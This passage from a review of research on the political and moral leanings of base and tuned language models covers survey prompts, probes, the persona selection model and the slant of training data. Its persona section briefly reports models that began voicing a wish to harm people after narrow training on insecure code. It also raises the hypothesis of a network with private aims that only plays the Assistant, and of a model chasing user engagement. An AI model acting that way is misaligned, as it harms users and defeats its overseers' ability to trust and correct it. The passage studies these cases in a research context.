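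The prompts suit tuned models better because they are long instructions that ask for a fixed data format and refer to "your default political viewpoint". All five also list the supportive answer first, so a model that tended to copy the first label would agree with itself across prompts whatever the post was about. The base models' agreement was only 63% to 70%, so their choices between support and opposition were far from fixed, and some of that agreement could come from tendencies like copying the first label.

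### Forced choices and free answers

The objection that multiple-choice questions create the opinions they are supposed to measure comes largely from *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). The paper examines the Political Compass Test, a website quiz with 62 statements that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

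Röttger and colleagues left out the instruction to choose an option when they tested ten tuned models. Even the most compliant model failed to choose about a quarter of the time, and three of the four GPT models never chose. In a sample of 100 replies without a choice, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion. The researchers then tried increasingly forceful prompts, including one in which the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, but GPT-4 almost never did.

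"Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?" argues that if a model takes a side only when forced to, its choice is weak evidence of its values. The forced answers were also unstable. Across ten slightly different ways of asking for an opinion, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view".

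Next, the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model did the reverse on any statement. If the change of format had only added noise, some answers would have shifted in each direction, so the multiple-choice format was probably pushing the models towards agreement.

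Researchers force a base model to choose by discarding the probability of everything except the answer letters after the model has run, so the prompt doesn't need to include threats. The objection to forced choices is at least as serious here, because the discarded text might have contained a clearer position or shown that the model was not answering the question at all.

Two studies from 2026 develop the objection further, though they too tested only tuned models. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models under 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other settings. They split the variation in a model's position C into two parts:

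Var(C) = average over prompts of Var(C | prompt) + variance over prompts of E(C | prompt).

The first part is the model's uncertainty when the prompt stays the same, and the second is how far its average position moves when the prompt changes. Lowering the temperature reduced the uncertainty but increased the movement between prompts, especially for the Qwen models. A researcher who always takes the most likely answer therefore sees less randomness and more sensitivity to wording, although the model has not changed.

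Debevc and colleagues also found that a model can land near the center of the compass because its answers don't depend on the statements. They averaged over reversed orders and labels, so a model that chose by position would end up in the middle. Gemma 3 1B ended up there, and its answers to individual statements pointed left or libertarian almost exactly half the time, as random answers would. Without this averaging, a model that always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 towards authoritarian on a scale that ends at 10.

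A model's apparent politics can also depend on whether it answers a questionnaire or votes on specific proposals. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the policy questions from the same Swiss election service that Haller and colleagues used, and the models agreed most with left and center-left parties. When eight leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums after reading the official summaries, they agreed most with center and center-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. Grok voted no on 94% of the referendums and Mistral on 83%, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. Barmettler notes that part of the change may come from replacing four answer options with two, but that would not explain why the models agreed most with different parties.

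### Moral judgments found by search

All these tests measure whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. *Are language models rational?*, a philosophy paper from 2024, argues that a base model has no obligation to be logically coherent, because its function is to learn its training data, which are not coherent. But a model could still have learned coherent sets of judgments from incoherent text, and researchers can look for them.

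Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, devised a way to do this without human labels. It starts by marking a few statements, typically eight, as true or false at random. The program then picks another statement, puts all the labeled ones before it in the prompt, and gives it whichever label the base model finds more likely. It repairs any contradictions and calculates a score for the whole set:

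score = α × Σ log P(label | statement, all the other labels) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. If a new label raises the score, the program keeps it. If not, the program usually rejects it, and it becomes stricter as the search goes on. It can also return to earlier statements and relabel them, so the random labels at the start need not survive.

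Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied the method to four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One of their datasets contains 2,024 everyday moral claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." When asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the human judgments barely more often than chance, while Llama 3.1 70B agreed about 75% of the time. The method's labels matched at least 81% of the human judgments for every model.

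Results varied with the kind of moral question. Mistral 7B rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense cases from a second dataset, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have moral reasoning abilities that direct questions don't bring out.

The results are good evidence that the models had learned what people commonly consider right and wrong. Random starting labels and a rule against contradictions could not produce that much agreement by themselves. Wen and colleagues showed this by using the search to look for a preference no model could have guessed, for poems that mention the sun. The search did no better than chance.

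But a judgment that appears after a search is different from one that a model gives when asked. The program tries many labels and discards those that don't fit, which partly explains why the final set is coherent. The model's task is also much easier by the end, because dozens of labeled examples in the prompt show what kind of judge it is imitating and it only has to continue the pattern. On the mixture-of-authors account, the search builds a document by one consistent author, whereas the original prompt gave almost no clue about the author.

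The method also favors judgments on which most authors agree. The second dataset's makers discarded ambiguous cases and kept those on which their annotators largely agreed. On abortion or gun control, each answer might be easy to predict from the others in both a consistently liberal set and a consistently conservative one. The search would then return one of these sets, perhaps depending on its random start, and the result would not show that the model leaned that way without being given the other answers.

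### Which kinds of stability base models show

When a question is reworded without changing its meaning, large base models give the possible answers about the same probabilities as before. This is the best-supported kind of stability in their opinions. Single answers are much less stable, because the probabilities are often close to even and either answer can come up.

There is little evidence that base models hold a coherent position across related questions when the prompt gives no clue about the author. Their low topic inconsistency could come from indecision, and OLMo's repeated "no" to every question shows that consistent answers can be weak evidence of an opinion. Base models become much more coherent when the prompt already contains compatible judgments, but the position then comes from the document as much as from the model.

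## Llama 3.1 completing political sentences before and after post-training

The first few words of a sentence can determine the position a base model expresses. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Some were about contested policies, and others were about historical events, science or everyday matters such as cooking a steak. There were no lettered answer options, so a preference for certain letters could not affect the results.

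| Opening | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion access in America should be | "a right, not a privilege", then a figure for counties with no abortion provider | "A complex and sensitive topic", then arguments for and against |
| Medicare for All would | "be a disaster for the American people", then an attack on the Democrats | A neutral description of the proposal |
| Donald Trump's presidency was | "a disaster for the environment", then the Biden administration's efforts to undo the damage | The dates of the presidency and a list of its key aspects |
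| The Heritage Foundation promotes | "free enterprise, limited government, individual freedom" and other values | A sentence calling it a conservative think tank, then a numbered list of its positions |
| The best way to cook a steak is | To sear it and finish it in the oven | "a matter of personal preference", then several methods |

The base model's text about the Heritage Foundation reads like the foundation's publicity. Given "The ACLU fights for", the base model switched to "we" and wrote as the ACLU. The tuned model described both organizations from the outside, and Tam reports that it gave balanced text for every political prompt.

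A single author with a fixed position on the left-right scale probably wouldn't write all of the base model's completions. The mixture account easily explains most of them. People who support abortion rights are more likely to use the phrase "abortion access", and a sentence that begins by saying what an organization promotes often comes from that organization's website.

Medicare for All, a proposal for government health insurance for every American, fits less well. The name comes from the policy's supporters, and both sides make predictions about what it would do. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), a companion paper, used the same opening because it could plausibly continue for or against the policy. The base model's hostile answer may therefore have been one of two likely continuations. The examples include only one completion per opening, so they show that the base model writes as a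 partisan but not how often it would take each side.

### A direction that separates the parties

The tuned model's balanced text could mean that post-training removed what the base model had learned about partisanship, or that the model still has this information but doesn't use it. To find out which, Tam looked at the numbers inside the network.

Llama 3.1 8B processes text in 32 layers. At each layer it represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, called a hidden state. The numbers have no labels, but a linear probe can test whether they contain a particular piece of information. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

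score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆.

The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far along it a given state lies.

Tam trained a probe at every layer of the tuned model to score Republican tweets higher than Democratic ones, using 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. Tam evaluated the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

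In the first five layers the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70, so the hidden states there contained little beyond the party associations of individual words. The AUC passed 0.92 by layer 14 and changed little after that. Tam chose layer 18 for the main analysis because the partisan signal was stable by then and later layers could still use it. On tweets not used in training, the probe at that layer had an AUC of 0.935.

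When Tam asked the same model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4% of the time. The gap between the two figures suggests that the hidden states contain more information about party than the model's answers do, though the figures aren't directly comparable because many tweets have no partisan content and any answer about them is a guess. As with the lettered poll questions, a direct question seems to be a poor way to find out what a model has learned.

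The probe shows that the model can recognize partisan writing. Any good predictor of political text needs this ability, so having it isn't evidence that the model itself favors a party.

### How the scores changed after post-training

Tam then ran the 84 openings through both versions of Llama and scored their hidden states at layer 18 with the probe from the tuned version.

| | Lowest score | Highest score | Range | Standard deviation |
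|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.500 | 1.253 | 1.753 | 0.235 |
| Tuned | −0.011 | 0.388 | 0.399 | 0.07 |

The base model's highest score came from the Heritage Foundation opening and its lowest from the ACLU opening, with the abortion access opening nearly as low at −0.486. The tuned model's range was less than a quarter as wide. The Heritage Foundation opening accounts for much of the base model's range, but without it the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20, nearly three times the tuned model's.

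Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as degrees of partisanship, because the probe learned its direction from the tuned version. The scores also seem too large for that reading. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 with a standard deviation of 0.097, so the base model's score for "The Heritage Foundation promotes" is about 12 standard deviations above a typical Republican tweet. Four words of plain description can't be that much more partisan than Republican politicians' tweets, so some of the spread must come from other differences between the two models' hidden states.

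The prompt format may also have made the tuned model's scores more alike. The model's replies usually start a new sentence instead of finishing the one they were given, which suggests that it received each opening as a chat message. A chat template ends every message with the same markers, so if Tam measured the hidden states at those markers, the identical last tokens would explain some of the similarity. Testing the tuned model on plain text would separate the effect of training from the effect of the template.

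Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each hidden state down into features, in this case 64 from a dictionary of 32,768. After training it on the congressional tweets, Tam ranked the features by how much they revealed about party, read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the top features, and picked out five that seemed to represent recognizable political content. For example, one responded to attacks on Joe Biden and another to progressive arguments about abortion and guns.

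All five features were inactive on all 84 openings in the tuned model, but they weren't very active in the base model either. There, the anti-Biden feature was active on the Heritage Foundation opening, and the abortion and guns feature was active on six openings, including ones about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. Labels based on 30 tweets are evidently only rough guides to what a feature does.

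The wider counts don't depend on the choice of five. The base model used 706 different features across the openings, and the tuned model used 244. Of the 20 features that revealed the most about party, only one was active in the tuned model. These results are harder to dismiss, although the chat template could also have reduced the variety of features.

A probe can easily pick up something other than politics. Nearly all the tuned model's scores were slightly above zero, on the Republican side, even though its text was neutral. About two-thirds of the average score was a constant that came from the tweets used to train the autoencoder. Most of the remainder that Tam could trace to particular features came from one that responded to numbered lists, citations and formal language. Republicans had written 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam counted for this feature, so the probe scored formal style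 as Republican.

The partisan structure survives post-training, since the probe separates the two parties' tweets using the tuned model's hidden states. Tam concludes that post-training left the structure in place but disconnected it from what the model writes. "Disconnected" may be too strong, because Tam's companion paper found that the direction can still affect the tuned model's text. Tam also acknowledges that other models with different post-training may not show the same pattern.

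### Moral categories inside base models

Tam would have needed a probe trained on the base model to show directly that the base model separates the parties. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent for moral categories in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They compared the base and tuned versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, and built the directions separately in each model they tested.

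The categories come from moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, the researchers gathered about 200 short scenarios of someone violating it. For comparison, they also gathered scenarios of someone breaking a social convention without doing anything immoral. The direction for a concern was the average hidden state for its scenarios minus the average for the comparison scenarios.

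Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern. In all 35 combinations of a base model and a concern, posts about the concern scored higher along its direction than other posts did. This was a harder test than Tam's, whose probe was trained on congressional tweets and tested on others. But the weakest separations were slight, and the paper's general claim is only that every AUC exceeded 0.55. The researchers also used whichever layer worked best for each combination, which probably made the results look stronger.

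Base models can therefore tell moral concerns apart to some extent before post-training. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that classifiers could read emotions from the hidden states of base models as accurately as from those of tuned ones. Like the partisan direction, these findings show what the models recognize, and a model can recognize a position without holding it.

The effect of post-training on moral categories varied by model. It made care easier to distinguish in Llama 3.1 8B, made all five concerns harder to distinguish in Qwen2.5 7B, and changed Llama 3.1 70B very little. The compression that Tam found in one small model may therefore not be typical.

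### Who speaks when nobody is named

Unlike the Heritage Foundation opening, which suggests who might be writing, an opening such as "My job is to" leaves the model to supply a speaker. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave this opening to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along with "My purpose is to", "I exist to", "I would describe myself as" and "People would say I am". They collected 400 completions of each opening in each version of the experiment.

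Another model summarized the completions, and the researchers then created labels to fit what they found. Their labels for the speaker's purpose included therapists and counselors, coaches, religious figures, doctors, teachers, writers and programmers, and professionals such as lawyers and real estate agents. Another label covered parents, friends and people writing dating profiles. None of the ten labels was for an AI, which suggests that few completions had an AI speaker, although some could have been labeled "other".

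A base model therefore has a range of likely speakers rather than a single default persona, at least for these openings. The range probably reflects who writes such sentences online. People who publish a statement of their purpose often have a service to sell, so therapists and life coaches are likely to be more common among the speakers than in the population. Even "My job is to" suggests an author who is introducing their work.

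Lu and colleagues used these openings to find out where the assistant persona comes from. They asked tuned models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average hidden state for each character and for the models answering as themselves. The difference between a model's average as itself and its average across all the characters gave a direction that they call the Assistant Axis.

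Lu and colleagues then shifted the base models' hidden states along this direction towards the assistant end. The completions about purpose more often described supportive and professional roles, such as therapist or consultant, and less often described a religious or spiritual mission. The self-descriptions mentioned friendliness, kindness and helpfulness more often. They conclude that the assistant persona mostly builds on helpful human characters already present in the base model, and that post-training adds the idea of being an AI.

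They also had the base version of Gemma read the text the tuned version had written in character. The three main directions along which the characters differed were similar in the two models, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, where 1 means the same direction. This shows that the base model distinguishes the same kinds of character when it reads them, but not how often it would produce each one.

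A question addressed to "you" doesn't reliably make a base model speak as itself either. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked Pythia 410M about consciousness and inner life. Pythia 410M is a small base model trained on text from before chatbot conversations were common online. The questions came in five forms, including a plain question and answer and a story in which someone questions a chatbot. Out of 42,500 continuations collected at different points in training, only 62 contained a first-person statement about being an AI. Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. The usual speaker was a human, such as someone discussing meditation or answering a reporter.

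The base version of OLMo 2 1B learned from newer text that included chatbot conversations, but it still mostly wrote about AI in the third person. About 29% of its continuations referred to an AI this way. Of its first-person statements about being an AI, 74% occurred in the story about a chatbot. The base version produced about 6 continuations with a first-person statement for every 100 with a third-person reference, while the tuned version produced 195 for every 100.

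The training data help explain the change. Šekrst searched for the phrase "as an AI language model" and found no instances in Pythia's training text and 0.28 per billion tokens in a close substitute for OLMo 2's. The rate was between 2,400 and 2,900 per billion in the example conversations used for supervised fine-tuning. For these base models, "you" in a question such as "Do you support the death penalty?" would have referred to someone unknown, most likely a human. The models in this study are very small, and larger base models may be better at inferring that "you" refers to an AI.

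The tuned models' identity as AI depended heavily on the prompt format. When Šekrst removed the chat template, most of their descriptions of themselves as AI disappeared and they behaved much more like base models. Even with the template, 24 of the 25 diary entries that the finished version of OLMo 2 1B wrote as itself described a human day, with walks by a river and jogs through a park.

### The persona selection model

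In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the persona selection model, a general account of results like these. It holds that training on text teaches a network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the mixture formula, post-training gives much more weight to one kind of author whenever the text looks like a conversation with an assistant. On this account, the balanced lists Tam got from the tuned Llama are how the Assistant writes about politics, and the base model's partisans are other characters the network can still simulate.

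Some of the evidence comes from the side effects of narrow training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the requests in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same both times, so its content alone can't explain the difference. Someone who secretly plants a security flaw is probably malicious, while someone who writes one on request is only following instructions. The result fits the idea that training changed the network's estimate of what kind of character the Assistant is.

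Assistants also sometimes describe themselves as human, which is easier to explain if developers built the Assistant out of human characters. When asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie, though probably nobody had trained it to say that.

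Marks and colleagues also found that tuned models behave much like base models outside a conversation. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it continued the text as though the request were part of a data file. This result, from a far larger model, agrees with Šekrst's finding about the chat template. It also makes it more plausible that prompt format explains some of the difference between Tam's two versions of Llama.

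The account is easy to fit to results after the fact. If an assistant does something strange, one can usually think of a character who would have done it. Marks and colleagues attribute unusual mistakes, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant. That may be right, but it means that such behavior doesn't count against the theory. In a shorter statement, *persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is confident that the account captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete or will apply to future systems. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay critical of relying on personas to make superintelligent AI safe, accepts that training can select for traits such as helpfulness, but argues that persona theory is an incomplete model of how AI behaves, now and in the future.

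Critics who think something is missing disagree with the theory's supporters about whether the network has dispositions of its own. At one extreme, the network is like an actor with private aims who plays the Assistant only when doing so serves those aims. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the characters but has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate view, in which a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch to whichever character holds a user's attention, and so pursue engagement even though none of the characters had that goal.

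In an experiment that bears on this disagreement, researchers wrote a message in which a user offers an assistant two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer one of the tasks, such as a probability problem about dice, and strongly tends to avoid the other, a harmful request. The message stopped just before the result of the flip, and the model had to continue it. In one version, where heads meant the dice problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same bias towards the preferred task appeared across 50 versions of the message.

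The model was completing the user's message, so the Assistant was not speaking. Post-training may have given the network itself preferences that match the Assistant's, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text the network produces. Marks and colleagues think that either is possible, and that the experiment rules out only the view that a tuned model is purely a predictor of text.

The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each outcome of the coin flips a probability of about 50%, as an accurate predictor would. The test could have revealed a preference for one of the tasks that held no matter who was speaking, so this result is evidence against such a preference in one large base model. The choices were between tasks, though, not political outcomes.

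## Comparing the politics of open training data with the models trained on it

If the mixture-of-authors account is right, a base model given no clues about who is writing should have the same political lean as its training text. Researchers can check this for only a few models, because most companies keep their training data secret. The main exception is the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the full training data of its OLMo models.

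In 2025 a research team compared the political leanings of OLMo 2, Falcon 2 and Pythia with those of their training data, and in 2026 added Olmo 3. Every dataset contained more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, and the models mostly leaned left too. The average correlation between data and models was 0.88, but a model could score that high just by leaning slightly left on everything.

### Counting left and right documents

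The team randomly sampled documents from each dataset and used language models to label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. These are the results for OLMo 2's data.

| Dataset | Used for | Documents sampled | Left | Right | Left documents per right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Main pretraining | 299,915 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | Late pretraining | 200,000 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
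| Example answers | Supervised fine-tuning | 193,447 | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Ranked answers | Preference training | 313,609 | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

About 94% of Dolma was politically neutral. Neutral documents across the team's datasets included Python exercises, cancer research and sports reports. Left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones with taxation, Christianity and gun laws.

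Across all the datasets in the 2025 version, including those used to train Falcon 2 and Pythia, the ratio of left to right ranged from 2.3 to about 12. In the 2026 version, it ranged from 1.7 to 2.6 for the pretraining corpora and was 6.3 and 4.5 for Olmo 3's two post-training datasets.

The labels contain many errors. In the 2026 version, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B labeled each document, and the team tested them on 2,923 news articles that people had already rated. Qwen alone labeled 71% of the articles correctly. It was right on 73% of the right-leaning articles but only 51% of the left-leaning ones, and it labeled most of the left-leaning articles it got wrong as neutral. If web documents are mislabeled in the same way, the true ratio of left to right is higher than the measured one.

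Other errors could push the ratio the other way. The classifiers' instructions listed "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, but "estate tax" is the legal name, so even a lawyer's neutral explanation of the tax would contain a term listed as left-leaning. Party names can also mislead a classifier. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) found that party names biased language models' judgments of political statements even when the party was center-left or center-right, while human coders showed bias only with extreme parties.

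Qwen also labeled 10% of the neutral news articles as politically slanted. At that rate, mistakes alone would produce more slanted documents than the team found in Dolma. Qwen's error rate on Dolma must be lower, since Dolma includes text such as Python code, which is easier to recognize as neutral than a report about Congress, but a test on news articles doesn't measure how much lower.

As a check, the team counted documents from 94 news outlets whose leaning it had estimated from human ratings. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Olmo 3's main corpus and right-leaning ones 0.20%, so about 85% of these documents came from left-leaning outlets. However, 74 of the 94 outlets were left-leaning, so their share would have been 79% even if every outlet had supplied the same number of documents.

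A different set of ratings gives a different result. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) used the website Media Bias/Fact Check to classify the sources in FineWeb, a large web corpus. Hyperpartisan right-wing sources made up 24.8% of the 2025 release and hyperpartisan left-wing sources made up 22.4%, apparently as shares of the text from rated outlets.

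They also found that 58% of neutral news outlets block the crawler that collects pages for OpenAI's training data, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Blocking in this pattern removes neutral outlets from training data most often and right-leaning ones least often. FineWeb's share of text from websites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the increase.

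The leaning also depends on the subject. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), which covered 15 topics in the web corpus C4, found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion but a fairly even balance on economics. In Dolma, documents against free markets and deregulation outnumbered those in favor by about three to one. More than one analysis therefore supports a left-leaning majority on social questions, but the left-leaning majority on economics in Dolma may come from the choice of topics or classifier.

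### Scoring the models' answers

To find out where the models stood, the team used 239 policy statements in eight policy areas. It put each statement to a model in 72 versions and drew 30 answers to each version, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. The score was

S = (A − D) / (A + D),

where A is the number of answers that agree and D the number that disagree. It runs from −1 for constant disagreement to 1 for constant agreement.

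Suppose a model always agrees with 40 of the 72 versions and always disagrees with the other 32, so that its answer depends on the wording. Its 1,200 answers in agreement and 960 in disagreement give a score of 0.11. A model that agreed with every version about 56% of the time, which is close to chance, would get the same score. A person who mildly favors the policy would say so each time, but neither model does.

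The formula also ignores answers that neither agree nor disagree. A model that agreed 120 times, disagreed 40 times and gave 2,000 nonsensical answers would score 0.5, which looks like a firm position. Pythia gave many invalid answers, so its scores need particular caution.

The base models' leanings were weak, which fits other evidence that base models score near the center on political tests. Olmo 3 and Falcon 2 had no statistically significant stance in two of the eight areas, and Pythia had none in four. The team attributes this to base models having trouble following instructions, even when the prompt is written as text to continue. Where the models leaned, they generally favored welfare, environmental protection, minority rights and international cooperation, and opposed free-market policies, budget cuts and limits on immigration, except that Pythia slightly favored limits on immigration.

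### What a correlation of 0.88 shows

The team also used a language model to label whether documents supported or opposed policies in the same eight areas. The next table shows the counts for OLMo 2's main corpus and the scores calculated with the same formula.

| Policy area | Documents in support | Documents opposed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 1,513 | 376 | 0.60 |
| Civil and minority rights | 4,219 | 1,137 | 0.58 |
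| Larger welfare state | 1,427 | 438 | 0.53 |
| International cooperation | 859 | 534 | 0.23 |
| Law and order | 1,310 | 1,774 | −0.15 |
| Limits on immigration | 413 | 588 | −0.17 |
| Free markets and deregulation | 681 | 2,134 | −0.52 |
| Budget cuts and debt reduction | 363 | 1,289 | −0.56 |

The team then calculated the Pearson correlation between each model's eight scores and those of its training data. It was 0.92 for the base version of Olmo 3 and its main corpus, 0.88 for Falcon 2, and 0.66 for Pythia, which was not statistically significant. The average was 0.88 across seven pairings of models and datasets, some of which matched a tuned model with its post-training data. The 2025 version of the study reported 0.87.

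The correlations are based on only eight policy areas, so their confidence intervals are wide. They run from 0.62 to 0.99 for base Olmo 3 and from 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon 2.

How the areas are defined also makes a high correlation easy to get. Support is the left-leaning position in the first four rows of the table and the right-leaning one in the last four, so a source that leans left on everything has four positive scores and four negative ones. A hypothetical model that leaned left by the same tiny amount everywhere, scoring 0.05 in the first four areas and −0.05 in the others, would have a correlation of 0.93 with the Dolma scores in the table, because correlation ignores the overall size of the scores. Its scores would not reflect which issues Dolma's documents lean most strongly on, yet it would match Dolma better than the real models match their own data on average.

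So the correlation mainly shows that the data and the models both lean left. The evidence that the data influence the models would be stronger if a model leaned furthest on the topics where its data lean furthest. The team found that law and order had the weakest leaning in most of the datasets and in most of the models, which is one sign of this pattern.

Another difficulty is that the corpora resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of the four pretraining datasets. Olmo 3's corpus is so similar to RefinedWeb, the corpus behind Falcon 2, that the correlations imply base Olmo 3 must correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.76 or higher. A high correlation therefore can't identify the corpus a model learned from. The team found reliable differences between corpora in the strength of some stances, especially on international cooperation and free markets. A good test would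 be to check whether the models differ in the same way.

The direction of Olmo 3's leanings stayed the same after post-training, and the correlation rose only slightly, to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. The team suggests that pretraining had already established the match. But the fine-tuning data lean the same way as the pretraining data, and significantly more strongly in five of the eight areas, so the comparison can't show whether a tuned model kept its leaning from pretraining or learned it again during fine-tuning. The team also acknowledges that the correlations don't show that changing the data would change the model. Testing that would require an experiment that adds or removes text.

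### Supreme Court cases

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, also compared models with people. They used a survey in which at least 1,500 Americans gave their views on each of 32 Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and gun control. They asked eight tuned models the same questions and collected 30 answers per case. To measure opinion in the training data, they searched five corpora for keywords and the names of the parties to each case, and had Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the Court's decision from 1 to 5.

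Two tuned versions of the first OLMo correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63, but neither correlated significantly with the survey responses of Democrats, Republicans or the public as a whole. These were the only models in the study whose exact pretraining data were available.

This result is harder to explain as a general lean to the left, because a model that simply favored liberal rulings would have matched the Democrats in the survey as well as the corpus. The correlations are also less likely to be due to chance, since they are based on 32 cases instead of eight policy areas. Still, even a correlation of 0.63 leaves about 60% of the variation between cases unexplained.

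Xu and colleagues tested whether one correlation was higher than another using the Williams test, which accounts for the dependence between correlations that involve the same model and the same 32 cases. Both OLMo models matched Dolma significantly better than they matched people. For Llama 3 70B, the correlation with the RedPajama corpus (0.53) was not significantly higher than the correlation with Democrats (0.48).

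The results for other models make the link to training data less clear. GPT-4o also matched Dolma, RedPajama and a third corpus, OSCAR, significantly better than it matched people, although OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not significantly match the corpora closest to its own training data. A match with Dolma might therefore reflect web text in general, or something language models have in common.

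The document ratings and the model answers both come from language models. If Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o interpret a legal question in the same way, Llama's ratings of the documents will resemble GPT-4o's answers for a reason unrelated to the documents. The survey respondents' answers didn't pass through a language model, so they don't get this added similarity to Llama's ratings.

Llama's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's, which is decent but leaves room for large errors on individual cases. In *Trump v. Vance*, the Court held that a sitting president had no absolute immunity from a state prosecutor's demand for tax records. Dolma's documents on the case averaged 1.51, which would mean strong opposition to the ruling, while 61% of the public and 86% of Democrats supported it. Since Dolma is mostly left-leaning, it seems more likely that Llama misrated these documents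 than that they favored Donald Trump's side so strongly.

### Why common views may not have the most influence

Both comparisons count every document in a corpus equally, or nearly so, but documents don't contribute equally to training. A long essay gives a model far more tokens to learn from than a short comment, and a developer can train on the same text many times. For example, *It's All Training* (2026) describes a small model trained on about 17 passes through English Wikipedia. If 1% of a corpus gets 17 passes and the rest gets one, that 1% makes up about 15% of the training text.

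The order of the training text may matter too. Many developers now end pretraining with mid-training, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) falls. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that adding Dolmino at this stage significantly improved OLMo 2's results on many benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure skills, not political views, but the gains show that a small dataset can have a large effect if it comes late.

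Before any of this, quality filters decide which web pages enter the corpus. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes building FineWeb-Edu by having the tuned version of Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages for educational value, training a classifier on the scores, and applying it to the rest. This cut 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Such filters respond to style as well as content. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) found that rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia would reverse the FineWeb-Edu filter's decision on about 7% of them.

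Filtering for encyclopedic prose could easily favor the views of the people who write it. Counts from a finished corpus like Dolma already include this effect, so it explains differences between the corpus and the internet, not between the corpus and the model. Researchers studying Olmo 3 found that filtering seems to change how strongly a corpus leans on some issues but not the direction in which it leans.

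A document's influence also depends on the prompt. On the mixture account, when the prompt is a question with a blank for the answer, the model's output should depend most on training text with that layout, and less on opinion columns. Instruction data, which consist of requests and replies, could therefore affect survey answers far more than their share of the corpus suggests.

### Instruction data and chatbot text in base models

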